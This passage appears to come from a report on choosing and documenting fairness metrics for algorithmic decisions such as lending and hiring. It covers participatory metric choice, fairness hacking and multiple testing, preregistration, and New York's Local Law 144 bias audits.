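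Australia's forms address the definition of fairness more directly. The pilot version, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *4. Fairness*, included questions about whether agencies had "a clear definition of what constitutes a fair outcome" and a way of measuring fairness. Its later guidance, in *5. Fairness*, recommends that agencies consult experts and affected people about the value judgements involved, and document their definition and how they balanced competing priorities. An agency that followed this advice would have most of what it needs to justify its choice of metric. If a form required only "fairness testing", the agency could report whichever test was easiest to run.

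A company can also have its own auditors, separate from the product team, examine its engineers' work. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a process for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The auditors first examine the intended use and its possible social effects, then map the people involved. Next they collect documents, including datasheets and model cards, and test the system. Finally, they weigh the results against the company's ethical principles and draw up a plan to deal with the risks.

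Internal auditors can see code, data and design records before launch, which outsiders rarely can. At the lender, they could check whether the team had considered refused applicants before it settled on a metric. But they work for the same company as the engineers and judge the system against the company's own principles. If those principles refer only to "fairness", the auditors face the same choice among metrics as the team.

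### How product teams choose

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams had trouble choosing performance metrics and deciding which groups to compare when planning disaggregated evaluations. They had little contact with the people affected or with experts in the field where the system would operate. Business priorities also led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups.

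Those interviews took place before generative AI became common in products, but later work describes similar habits. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its summary of earlier research, that some AI experts use their organisation's standard metrics or repeat the ones from a previous evaluation. Reusing metrics makes results easier to compare over time, but a choice made for one product can then spread to others without anyone defending it again.

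Reviewers can miss such a choice because no one writes down its premises. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who worked on machine learning, including engineers, data scientists and managers, and asked them to analyse aloud passages from the documentation of three language models. They found that practitioners often dealt with assumptions only in reaction to events and recorded them vaguely. The participants were mostly men from richer countries, and the study was not specifically about fairness metrics.

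Mothilal and colleagues treat an assumption as a premise in an argument, so reviewers can look for assumptions by asking what would have to be true for the team's conclusion to follow. The lender concludes that equal true positive rates make its system fair to applicants. This follows only if repayment records mean the same thing in both groups, a loan benefits someone who can repay it, and refused applicants have no serious grievance beyond the loss of a deserved loan. If the documentation states these premises rather than just "metric: equal opportunity", reviewers can check them. A debt adviser could object, for example, that some people repay by going without food or heating, so repayment alone doesn't show that a loan helped them.

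Popular documentation formats do little to draw out these premises. Mothilal and colleagues note that model cards and datasheets contain no direct questions about assumptions, and instead use questions about stages of the work to try to uncover them. A reviewer could add a question to the form about which assumptions, if false, would make this metric the wrong one.

### What 26 potential borrowers chose

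Luo and colleagues asked people with no training in AI to do the expert's job of choosing fairness metrics. They recruited 30 people locally, through social media and university channels, for individual sessions of nearly two hours. Participants used software that showed them 200 loan applicants from the German Credit dataset and a model's predictions of the applicants' creditworthiness. The software also explained eight fairness metrics in words, charts and worked calculations.

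Each participant first picked the features on which the system should not discriminate, such as gender or age, and ranked them. They then matched each feature with an existing metric or one they invented, and set the most unfairness they would accept. Finally, they could change their ranking. The researchers excluded four people who cared about which information the model used to judge whether someone could afford a loan, rather than how its results differed between people. The other 26 produced 128 pairs of features and metrics.

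| Metric | Comparison | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | The same person with one feature changed | 31 |
| Custom metric | Usually a combination of existing metrics | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rates | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Selection rates among people who are alike in a relevant respect | 18 |
| Consistency | Similar people | 18 |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 10 |
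| Demographic parity | Selection rates | 0 |

Only six of the 26 participants used the same metric, or the same combination of metrics, for every feature they selected. Of the other 20, ten used three metrics, eight used two and two used four. One participant, for example, matched gender with conditional statistical parity, foreign worker status with equal opportunity and credit history with consistency.

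They also considered attributes well outside those protected by law. Gender and foreign worker status each concerned 21 people and age concerned 20, but 15 were also concerned about whether an applicant had a telephone registered in their name. One of them called it "nonsense" that this should count. An expert who examined only gender and age would have missed a concern that most of these people shared.

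An expert who picked a single metric for all the features would also have disagreed with most of the participants' choices, since even the most popular metric, counterfactual fairness, accounted for only 24% of the pairs. The lender may therefore need to justify its metric separately for each attribute. For instance, it could compare true positive rates by sex and test whether changing only the telephone entry would change a decision. The results also fit poorly with rules like Microsoft's 2022 allocation goal, because nobody chose to compare selection rates without adjusting for other differences. The 18 choices of conditional statistical parity come closer to that goal once a team has accounted for justifiable factors.

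The participants set strict limits on unfairness, averaging 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalized odds by foreign worker status, whereas developers often allow a ten-point gap. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the limits for different metrics are not on a common scale. A lender may also be unable to show that it meets them. If true positive rates are about 0.80, it would need roughly 1,200 people who would repay in each group to measure the gap between groups with a margin of error of 3.2 points, while the participants saw 200 applicants in total.

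The study's sample and design are stronger reasons not to treat these choices as a vote on lending policy. Nineteen of the 30 recruits were in their twenties, all but one had a university degree, and 16 had never applied for a loan. The tasks also did not show them who would lose a loan if the lender met their limits, so they could set strict limits without weighing that harm. The software's charts comparing applicants by gender were unreliable because they used the German Credit column from which nobody can recover a borrower's sex, and they may have influenced the limits people set for gender.

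The study is stronger evidence that people outside the field can reason about metrics than that they would agree on one. Nine participants said understanding the metrics took considerable time and effort, and ten changed their priorities during the session. A short survey asking people to pick their favourite definition would not have recorded either.

### How Wikipedia editors set a threshold together

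Luo and colleagues studied people individually, so nobody had to compromise. In *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested a group decision in workshops with members of the English and Dutch Wikipedia communities. These communities use machine learning to predict the quality of edits and help moderators find bad ones. The toolkit let participants compare models with different strengths, discuss which best matched their community's values, and agree on a threshold for the prediction system.

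Editors can reasonably disagree about the threshold. If moderators check every slightly suspicious edit, they will catch more vandalism but also question more honest contributions, which could drive away newcomers. Shen and colleagues found that the toolkit helped participants understand such trade-offs, negotiate over them and reach an informed decision together. They did not measure whether the chosen thresholds improved Wikipedia.

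The workshops used model cards to help people choose between models, whereas a company would normally write a card after its developers had chosen. Borrowers would be harder to organise than Wikipedia editors, who share a project and are used to settling rules by discussion. Loan applicants have no common forum and compete for a lender's money.

### Whether participation should decide the metric

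The people affected by a system have to live with its errors and may know about harms its developers have not considered, which are good reasons to involve them in choosing the metric. But a lender that invites its current customers to a panel will hear from people who got loans. It would miss the 140 applicants in the earlier example whom the model refused although they would have repaid, and those are the people equal opportunity is meant to protect. The lender would have to recruit refused applicants separately, and pay them for their time if it wanted to hear from more than the most determined critics.

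Even a representative panel could disagree. Luo and colleagues suggest choosing the most common pairs of features and metrics, with the most common limits, but warn that this could reproduce widespread prejudices. Negotiation might produce a better compromise, though it is hard with many people and can end in deadlock. Software could also try to satisfy everyone's preferences at once, but these methods are at an early stage, and no software can remove the mathematical conflicts between metrics that arise when groups have different base rates.

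Having experts choose instead of the public would not remove the difficulty. Z-Inspection, an assessment method, brings together specialists from many fields to turn broad European values into specific measurements. One panel examined a system that recognises cardiac arrests in emergency calls. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp object that bringing experts together does not settle what they should base their choice on or how they could justify it. The same objection applies to a panel of borrowers, so whoever decides should have to give reasons that others can challenge.

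Consultation can also change nothing if the organisation is free to ignore it. In Amsterdam, a council representing welfare recipients objected to a fraud-detection model, but the city piloted it anyway. An elected government may be entitled to overrule an advisory body, but the council's involvement is then little evidence that the people affected accepted the system.

The lender could sensibly have its engineers first work out which policies are possible, then show a panel how many repaid loans, refusals and defaults each policy would produce in each group. The panel could recommend a metric and a limit. The head of personal lending would make the decision and answer any objections in writing. If the panel still objected, a risk committee outside the lending department would have to approve the choice before release. Borrowers would not get a veto, but the team that built the model could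 not overrule them on its own.

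## Fixing the metric before the results are known

The lender's sample entry shows that it chose its metric on 2 March and added the results on 20 April. Without these dates, a reader could not rule out that the team had calculated every metric first, kept the ones its model passed and then written a reason for choosing them. That reason might still be sound, since there are reasonable arguments for all the common metrics. A written justification therefore protects against selective reporting only if it was written before the results were known.

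*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two forms of fairness hacking. In the intra-metric form, an analyst keeps one metric and adds or removes attributes until the result looks right. In the inter-metric form, the analyst keeps the same attribute and searches for a metric that gives the desired result. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one produces a statistically significant result. P-hackers want to find an effect, but a fairness hacker may want either result. A company usually hopes to find no gap, while its critics may hope to find one.

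### Two truthful reports on one lender

The lender's developer could truthfully report that, in both groups, 80% of repayers get a loan and 80% of approvals are correct, while leaving out the two metrics on which the model fails. A campaigner could use the same 2,000 applications to report, just as truthfully, that group B's approval rate is only 40% of group A's. People who read only one report would form opposite views of the lender, depending on which one they read.

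The developer could also hide a gap without changing the metric. Suppose group B consists of two communities, and the model approves 132 of 150 repayers (88%) in one and 28 of 50 (56%) in the other. Overall, it approves 160 of group B's 200 repayers, which is the 80% in the report and the same rate as for group A. Only a reader who sees separate figures for the two communities would learn that repayers in the smaller one are 24 percentage points less likely to get a loan than repayers in group A.

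Either report could be written in good faith. Meding and Hagendorff call the COMPAS dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but add that they cannot say either side did it on purpose. "Hacking" seems too strong a word for two organisations that each defended a reasonable metric. But someone who saw only one side's figures would still have been misled, so honest teams also have reason to commit to a metric in advance.

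### False alarms from many comparisons

Changing the attributes works partly because of chance. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests on a model that treats everyone alike, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Meding and Hagendorff used invented data on 100 people to demonstrate the problem. They gave each person 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and assumed an algorithm that was right 75% of the time, with no bias against anyone. Some attributes still showed large gaps between groups. Testing all 1,000 at the 5% significance level should produce about 50 false alarms, and an analyst could present any of them as proof of discrimination.

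The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must meet a level of 0.25% instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to just under 5%. Confidence intervals widen accordingly.

Meding and Hagendorff applied the correction to real data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health care use. They trained a model to predict how much care people would use, then compared its results across 134 binary attributes. The gaps by race were as follows, in percentage points.

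| Metric | Gap | Ordinary 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Demographic parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

All three gaps are significant before the correction, but only the gap in demographic parity remains so afterwards. Meding and Hagendorff argue that this shows why analysts need to adjust their intervals. It also shows how a company could abuse the adjustment. If the company had planned to test only race, the unadjusted interval is the right one, and the model fails on equal opportunity. But the company could add 133 attributes that nobody had asked about, widening the interval until it included zero, and then report that it had found no significant gap. Because the correction depends on the number of tests, the list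 of attributes also needs to be fixed in advance.

### Why the correction doesn't help with a choice of metric

The Bonferroni correction deals with gaps that arise by chance, but most disagreements between metrics are real. If the lender corrects for testing four metrics, the interval is about 25 to 35 points for its gap in selection rates and about 10 to 20 points for its gap in false positive rates, both far from zero. The true positive rates and the shares of correct approvals still match, so a developer who reports only those two metrics can apply the correction properly and still hide the gaps in the other two.

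Meding and Hagendorff made the same point with a deliberately biased algorithm whose accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups. Several metrics showed a significant bias, but three did not, including demographic parity and average odds, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. To see how this can happen, suppose the algorithm is right for 95% of one group and 25% of the other, half of each group has the outcome, and errors are equally common among people with and without it. The true positive rates are then 0.95 and 0.25, and the false positive rates are 0.05 and 0.75. The two gaps are equal and opposite, so their average is zero. The selection rate is 0.50 in both groups, so demographic parity shows no bias either.

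In the health survey, too, the direction of the bias depended on the metric. Of 12 metrics, eight showed a bias against Black people and four a bias against white people. These counts include every gap, however small, so some of them may be noise. But someone who wanted to argue that the model favoured Black people could report those four metrics and leave out the other eight.

### Searching for a model that passes

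A team can also keep its metric and groups fixed and change the model. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination hacking" for choosing a model because it scores well on fairness in one sample, when the score may not hold for the people the model will assess. This can happen by accident. If 20 models all have a true gap of ten points, and each is measured on its own sample with a standard error of three points, the lowest measurement will be about 4.4 points on average. A team with a limit of five points would probably find a model that passes, and then see a gap of around ten points in use.

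Black and colleagues trained four types of model on mortgage data from the Boston area, using software meant to equalise selection rates by gender. They repeated this with ten random training and test splits. Separately, they trained and tested the models on data from Suffolk County, which includes the city, and then tested them on a more rural area nearby. The table shows the gap in selection rates in percentage points.

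| Model type | Average of ten divisions | Division that most favoured logistic regression | Suffolk County | More rural area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 30.6 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Logistic regression was the least fair of the four models on average, by a factor of about two, yet in one division it looked like the fairest. A company could publish the results for that division alone without changing its metric. Moving to a more rural area increased every gap and changed which model was fairest.

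Companies should be allowed to search for fairer models. Black, Koepke and Kim (2024) argue that US law should require companies in housing, employment and credit to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory algorithms before they use a model. Two models can be equally accurate and differ greatly in fairness, so a company that doesn't search may discriminate needlessly. The search should be separate from the final test. A team can compare as many models as it likes on one set of data, as long as it measures the chosen model on data not used in the search and reports how many models it tried.

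### Running every version of the evaluation

Registration narrows the choices before a test, whereas multiverse analysis makes them visible by trying them all. The analyst lists the decisions that could reasonably have gone another way, repeats the analysis for every combination and reports the whole range of results. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapted the method from psychology to fairness.

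Their models predicted which Americans on low incomes had public health insurance. The fairness score was the larger of two gaps between racial groups, in true positive rates and in false positive rates, so 0 meant perfect equality and 1 the greatest possible difference. The researchers varied whether they compared the white majority with everyone else or every group with every other, whether they kept or dropped certain small groups, and whether they used the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles alone or citizens alone. This gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate the same model.

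For 94.5% of the 61,440 models the researchers trained, the best and worst of these scores differed by at least 0.9. For 5.8%, the scores covered the entire range from 0 to 1. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 when the researchers compared all the groups on the full test data, and a perfect 0 under another evaluation.

These figures probably overstate how much freedom an honest evaluator has. Simson and colleagues included the option of dropping small groups because it is common practice, but they strongly discourage it. Some groups were also tiny, with the smallest making up about 0.01% of the data. If only one member of a group has the outcome, the group's true positive rate must be either 0 or 1, so a single prediction can push the score close to its maximum. A careful evaluator would reject many of the 28 versions, but a reader who sees only one score cannot tell which version produced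 it.

The 61,440 models came from nine design decisions, and here too the fairness scores ran from 0 to 1, but they were only weakly related to accuracy. The most influential decision was how to balance the training and test sets when dividing the data. It accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the cut-off for a positive prediction accounted for another 31%. Few teams would think of dividing the data as a fairness decision, so few would register it. A multiverse analysis can reveal such decisions, and it need not take much computation, because a random 1% of the models was enough to identify the most important decisions.

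An outsider with access to the model and the data can run this analysis afterwards, even if the company registered nothing. The analyst still has to choose a primary metric to calculate in every version, however. Simson and colleagues also warn against using the results to find the most flattering evaluation, which would make the method a very efficient form of fairness hacking.

### What the lender could register

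Preregistration means filing a time-stamped plan before the analysis. It is standard for randomised trials in medicine. According to *A manifesto for reproducible science*, one reason for introducing it was outcome switching, in which researchers change the outcome of interest once they know the results. A lender would be doing the same thing if it planned to test equal opportunity, failed that test and reported predictive parity instead.

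Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a version of pre-registration for machine learning. They show how much the choice of measure can matter with an example from research on how widely social media posts spread. A model can be almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post will be shared at least ten times, mainly because very few posts are. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result and present it as a success.

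Under their plan, researchers register twice. Before training, they record the question, outcome, features, data split and metrics. They register again after choosing a model and before testing it. The lender could adapt this plan.

| Part of the plan | What the lender could write | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Main metric | The gap in true positive rates, with a limit of 0.05 | Switching to another metric after a failure |
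| Other metrics | Selection rates, false positive rates and predictive parity, reported whatever they show | Leaving out the metrics that fail |
| Groups | A and B, and each community within B that has at least 50 repayers | Merging groups to hide a gap |
| Number of tests | Every planned comparison, with the correction for multiple testing | Picking out chance results, or adding attributes to widen the intervals |
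| Final model | The chosen model and the number of candidates, recorded before the test | Trying models on the test data until one passes |
| Test data | Applicants whose repayment nobody yet knows | Looking at the results before writing the plan |
| Amendments | The date of and reason for each change, with the original plan still available | Rewriting the plan without telling readers |

The lender should report all the metrics in the plan, because a single registered metric could still give a narrow picture. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a test of a hiring tool on 100 base candidates, each presented in ten versions with different demographic cues. Some versions looked acceptable when the analysts compared scores or counted who stayed near the top of the list, but raised a borderline concern when they checked whether the ranking was stable.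 But Meding and Hagendorff doubt that anyone should report every existing metric, since many rest on conflicting ideas of fairness. The lender can avoid both problems by choosing a few metrics and giving a reason for each.

An outside party could run the final test. In their work on D-hacking, Black and colleagues suggest that regulators test lending models on a hypothetical population that companies have not seen, much as they test banks against imagined financial crises. With enough attempts, developers can gradually tune their models even to a hidden test set, so the regulator would have to change it regularly. A lender without such a regulator could ask an auditor to hold back the repayment records and calculate the registered metrics.

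### Backdated plans and predictable results

The simplest way to cheat is to write the plan after seeing the results, and a date typed into a company's own document does little to rule that out. Public registries such as the Open Science Framework record when each plan was submitted and let its owner keep it private until later, so a bank would not have to show its plans to competitors. But a company could privately register five plans with five different metrics and reveal only the one that worked, so an auditor or regulator would need to see the full list of its registrations.

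A real time stamp doesn't help either if the plan is too loose. *Big little lies*, a review of p-hacking strategies, reports that registered plans are often vague, that researchers depart from them without saying so, and that some write them retrospectively. One response is the registered report, in which reviewers assess the plan before the study begins. Journals then typically commit to publishing the result whatever it is, as *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* explains. The lender's risk committee could likewise approve the plan and agree to publish the outcome before anyone runs the test.

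Existing data are harder to deal with. A bank holds years of repayment records, and its staff may have studied them long before they register anything. The lender in the table therefore uses applicants whose repayment outcomes nobody knows yet. This delays the results, since a loan can take years to be repaid or to default.

Registering a metric early doesn't make the choice neutral, even if the recorded date is accurate. The lender needs the base rates to see which metrics conflict, and if they differ by 30 points, it can predict before training a model that an accurate one will probably fail demographic parity. It could register equal opportunity for that reason alone. The date shows only that the team did not fit its reason to the test results, so reviewers still have to judge the reason itself. Registering demographic parity as one of the other metrics would at least force the lender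 to publish the gap it expected.

### Poor plans and unforeseen harms

A team that commits to a metric early may choose the wrong one. The developer of the hospital algorithm that predicted medical spending, for example, could have registered calibration for spending as its metric and passed the test while sicker Black patients missed out on care. If the developer later realised that spending was a poor measure of need, it should change the metric, record when and why it did so, and report the results on both the old metric and the new one. Readers can then judge whether the developer had a good reason for the change or just wanted a better result.

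Strict plans could also discourage people from looking for harms that nobody expected. Most of the potential borrowers whom Luo and colleagues interviewed objected to the use of telephone registration in credit decisions, a concern that few experts would have put in a plan. Software can also search for such problems. *FairTree* (2026) presents a method that searches combinations of characteristics for subgroups that a model serves badly. The paper recommends the method for exploration and warns that someone could hide a problem by reporting only some of its results.

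Registration allows unplanned analyses and only requires the analyst to label their findings as exploratory, because a search through hundreds of subgroups will turn up some gaps by chance. The team can then register a test of a suspected gap and run it on new data. But the team shouldn't use the label as an excuse for delay. If an unplanned analysis suggests that a model rejects nearly all disabled applicants, it is sensible to restrict the model while the new test runs.

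Some evidence from other fields suggests that registration changes what researchers report. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* cites findings that registered studies report more null results and smaller effects, and that other researchers replicate them more often. More careful researchers may also be more likely to register, so registration may not explain all of these differences. In fairness testing, effective registration should instead lead companies to report more failures, because they usually prefer to find no gap. Hofman and colleagues come closest to evidence from machine learning. They asked researchers to use their template in a practice exercise, and concluded that several might have overestimated their models' performance without it.

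### A registered fairness test for language models

In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) describe a test of how language models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities. They registered the plan publicly on 29 October 2026 but have not yet tested a model. They know of no earlier fairness benchmark for language models that published its hypotheses and its corrections for multiple testing before running any models.

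The plan contains four hypotheses. One is that models refuse harmless requests more often in Iraqi Arabic than in standard Arabic. Another is that they refuse requests about one community more often than identical requests about another, and a third is that this difference is larger in Iraqi Arabic. The last is that models rely on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The researchers will run the whole test twice on each model and count a hypothesis as supported only if it passes both times. They will correct for multiple tests with Holm's procedure, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. They also list comparisons they will not test, such as one named model against another, and commit to publishing any departure from the plan with its date, reason and effect.

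Alseelawi and Aljumaily's preparation shows how a team can avoid committing to a bad measure. In the stereotype test, a model chooses between two people and "cannot be determined". They decided to count only the answers that name a person, and to compare the share of stereotyped ones with a half. Checking instead whether the model picks the stereotyped person more than a third of the time could have mistaken overconfidence for prejudice, because a model that never answers "cannot be determined" and guesses at random between the two people would pick the stereotyped person half the time. They also postponed any hypothesis about the quality of longer answers because they had not yet written the scoring rules, and will add it as a dated amendment.

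They also reviewed their draft questions and found that 24 of 25 groups needed correction. Three prompts told the model to be balanced or to give equal depth, which was what the test was supposed to measure. If they had registered the first draft, these instructions would have partly defeated the test's purpose.

The refusal test will use 50 pairs of requests, but the researchers expect a model to treat the two versions differently in only about 15 pairs. They would then have a good chance of detecting a bias only if about 84% of those refusals went against the same group, so a finding of "no significant difference" would not rule out quite serious discrimination. They have promised to report the smallest effect they could have detected with any such finding. They have not finished the set of questions, and will register the final version separately before running any models. Both researchers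 belong to the team building Iraq's national language model, which may one day take the test, and they cite this conflict of interest as a reason for fixing the hypotheses first.

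## What laws require to be documented about fairness metrics

Some laws require organisations to document how they measured fairness, and they differ mainly in who chooses the metric. New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes one formula for hiring tools and requires employers to publish the result. The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lets the company that provides a high-risk system choose the metric, but requires it to keep a technical file. In American health care, the HTI-1 certification rule requires developers of predictive tools to disclose a list of facts, some about fairness, but doesn't name a metric.

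| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act | HTI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Tools that select or score people for jobs and promotions | High-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit | Predictive tools that developers supply with certified health record software |
| Who chooses the metric | The city | The provider | The developer |
| Groups compared | Sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations | The provider decides, in view of the people on whom the system will be used | The developer decides |
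| Reason for the metric | Not required | A description of why the performance metrics suit the system | A description of the approach to fairness |
| Who can see the results | Anyone | Regulators see the file, and customers receive instructions | Selected users of the software |
| Minimum fairness score | None | None | None |

### New York's formula

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement about whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

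The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how to calculate the impact ratio. If a tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor uses selection rates, as in the lending example.

Many tools only give scores, so there is a second version. It uses the scoring rate, which is the share of a category's members who score above the median for the whole sample:

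Impact ratio = scoring rate of a category / scoring rate of the highest-scoring category

Auditors make these comparisons by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. The categories come from a form on which employers report their workforce to the federal government. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of the law, points out that the categories leave out disability, age and religion.

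The employer has to post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each category. The summary also gives the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. It does not explain why the impact ratio suits the job or the tool, because the city chose that metric for all employers.

*§ 5-301 Bias Audit* of the Rules of the City of New York illustrates the calculation with an imaginary tool that screens the CVs of 2,571 applicants. These are some of the results.

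| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Men and women do about equally well overall, but the combined categories show a gap of ten points between white and Black men. The ratio in the last row is just below four-fifths, but that row contains only 17 people, and the ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them.

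The rule does not require confidence intervals, but readers can calculate them from the counts employers must publish. In the same example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule of thumb. The gap in selection rates is 8.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Requiring employers to publish the counts is one of the better features of the law, because reporting only "above 0.80" would hide this gap.

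The city's rule treats small groups less sensibly, because it sets the limit as a share of the data rather than a number of people. An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, although the summary must still give the category's size and rate and justify the exclusion. In the city's second example, where a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", a category of four people is 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include it. In a sample of 100,000, an auditor could exclude a category of 1,900 people, which is large enough for a precise comparison.

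### What the ratio would show about the lender

Local Law 144 does not cover loans, but the lending example shows what its formula measures. The lender's impact ratio of 0.40 is half the minimum under the four-fifths rule of thumb. The audit would not include the equal true positive rates, which were the lender's reason for considering its system fair.

To reach 0.80, the lender would have to approve 400 people in B, at least half of whom would default, or refuse at least 250 of A's 500 repayers. Whether either change is worth making depends on why the repayment rates differ, which the audit does not cover.

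The city's choice of the impact ratio still makes practical sense, because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed and so could not calculate true positive rates. The ratio also resembles the comparison US employers already use under federal guidelines on selection procedures.

When few people are rejected, a ratio of selection rates can make a large relative difference in rejection rates look small. If a first-round screen passes 90% of one group and 75% of another, the impact ratio is 0.83, but members of the second group are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The law's formula gives the same 0.83 for a tool that passes 9% and 7.5%, although the rejection rates are then 91% and 92.5%.

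The version for scores has a more serious weakness, because it compares the groups at the median and employers seldom use the median as their cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 100 people in each of two groups, and 50 in each group score above the overall median. The scoring rates are equal, so an audit of the scores alone would report an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 18 of them come from the first group, the selection rates are 18% and 2% and the ratio is 0.11.

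Combining data from several employers can also hide a disparity at one of them. The rule lets an employer rely on a shared audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women with the same tool. Nine select half of each sex, while the tenth selects 50 men and 20 women. The combined selection rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, for an impact ratio of 0.94. The tenth employer could lawfully post that figure, although its own ratio is 0.40. Sharing data helps small employers, whose own figures would be too imprecise to be of much use, but a shared audit would be more informative if each large employer also had to publish its own results.

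### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

Results from a fixed formula can be compared only if employers publish them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and, from 13 (3%), notices telling applicants about a tool.

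This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer doesn't use a hiring tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool is out of scope.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but is withholding it to reduce its legal risk.
- It has an audit, and it notified candidates by email or post.
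- It posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these cases would be breaches of the law, such as an employer that kept using a covered tool while it waited for its first audit, or one that withheld the results. But an outsider who sees only an employer's website cannot tell these cases from an employer with no tool. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance". They could measure how many employers visibly complied but not how many broke the law.

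Much of the uncertainty comes from the phrase "substantially assist". Under the city's rule, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A score that counts for 40% of a decision is covered if two other criteria count for 30% each. If the score and an interview count for 50% each, the score does not outweigh the interview, and the tool falls outside this part of the definition. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and neither applicants nor researchers can check the weights.

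Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fairly even-handed, but employers also had good reason not to publish worse results. According to *Null Compliance*, the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case could cost much more. No federal body had promised to protect employers from liability for figures they published under a local law. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general, and their average would probably overstate how fair those tools are.

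*Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, found that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. After industry lobbying, the city had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and the tools' vendors, partly because the legal duty falls on the employer while the vendor controls the software. They also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

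Auditors would gain business from a broader law, so they have a financial interest in complaining about its scope. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined to take part. But the auditors' account fits what the student investigators found from the outside. Their difficulty getting data matters particularly for fairness metrics, because an auditor who gets only a table of selections can calculate the impact ratio and little else. The auditor would need the model's inputs and some record of how the people it selected had performed to find out why the ratio is low or whether another metric would be more suitable.

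Local Law 144 also sets no minimum impact ratio. Under it, an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.40 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The theory was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools and that reputational pressure would lead vendors to improve the tools. Applicants can avoid those employers only if they find the audits and have other jobs to apply for.

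### Checks by the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly in response to complaints. Its then commissioner told the city council that the department was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had been given no new resources to enforce the law when it passed, and had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department took what Mayuga called "an education-first approach".

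The New York State Comptroller audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the rules.

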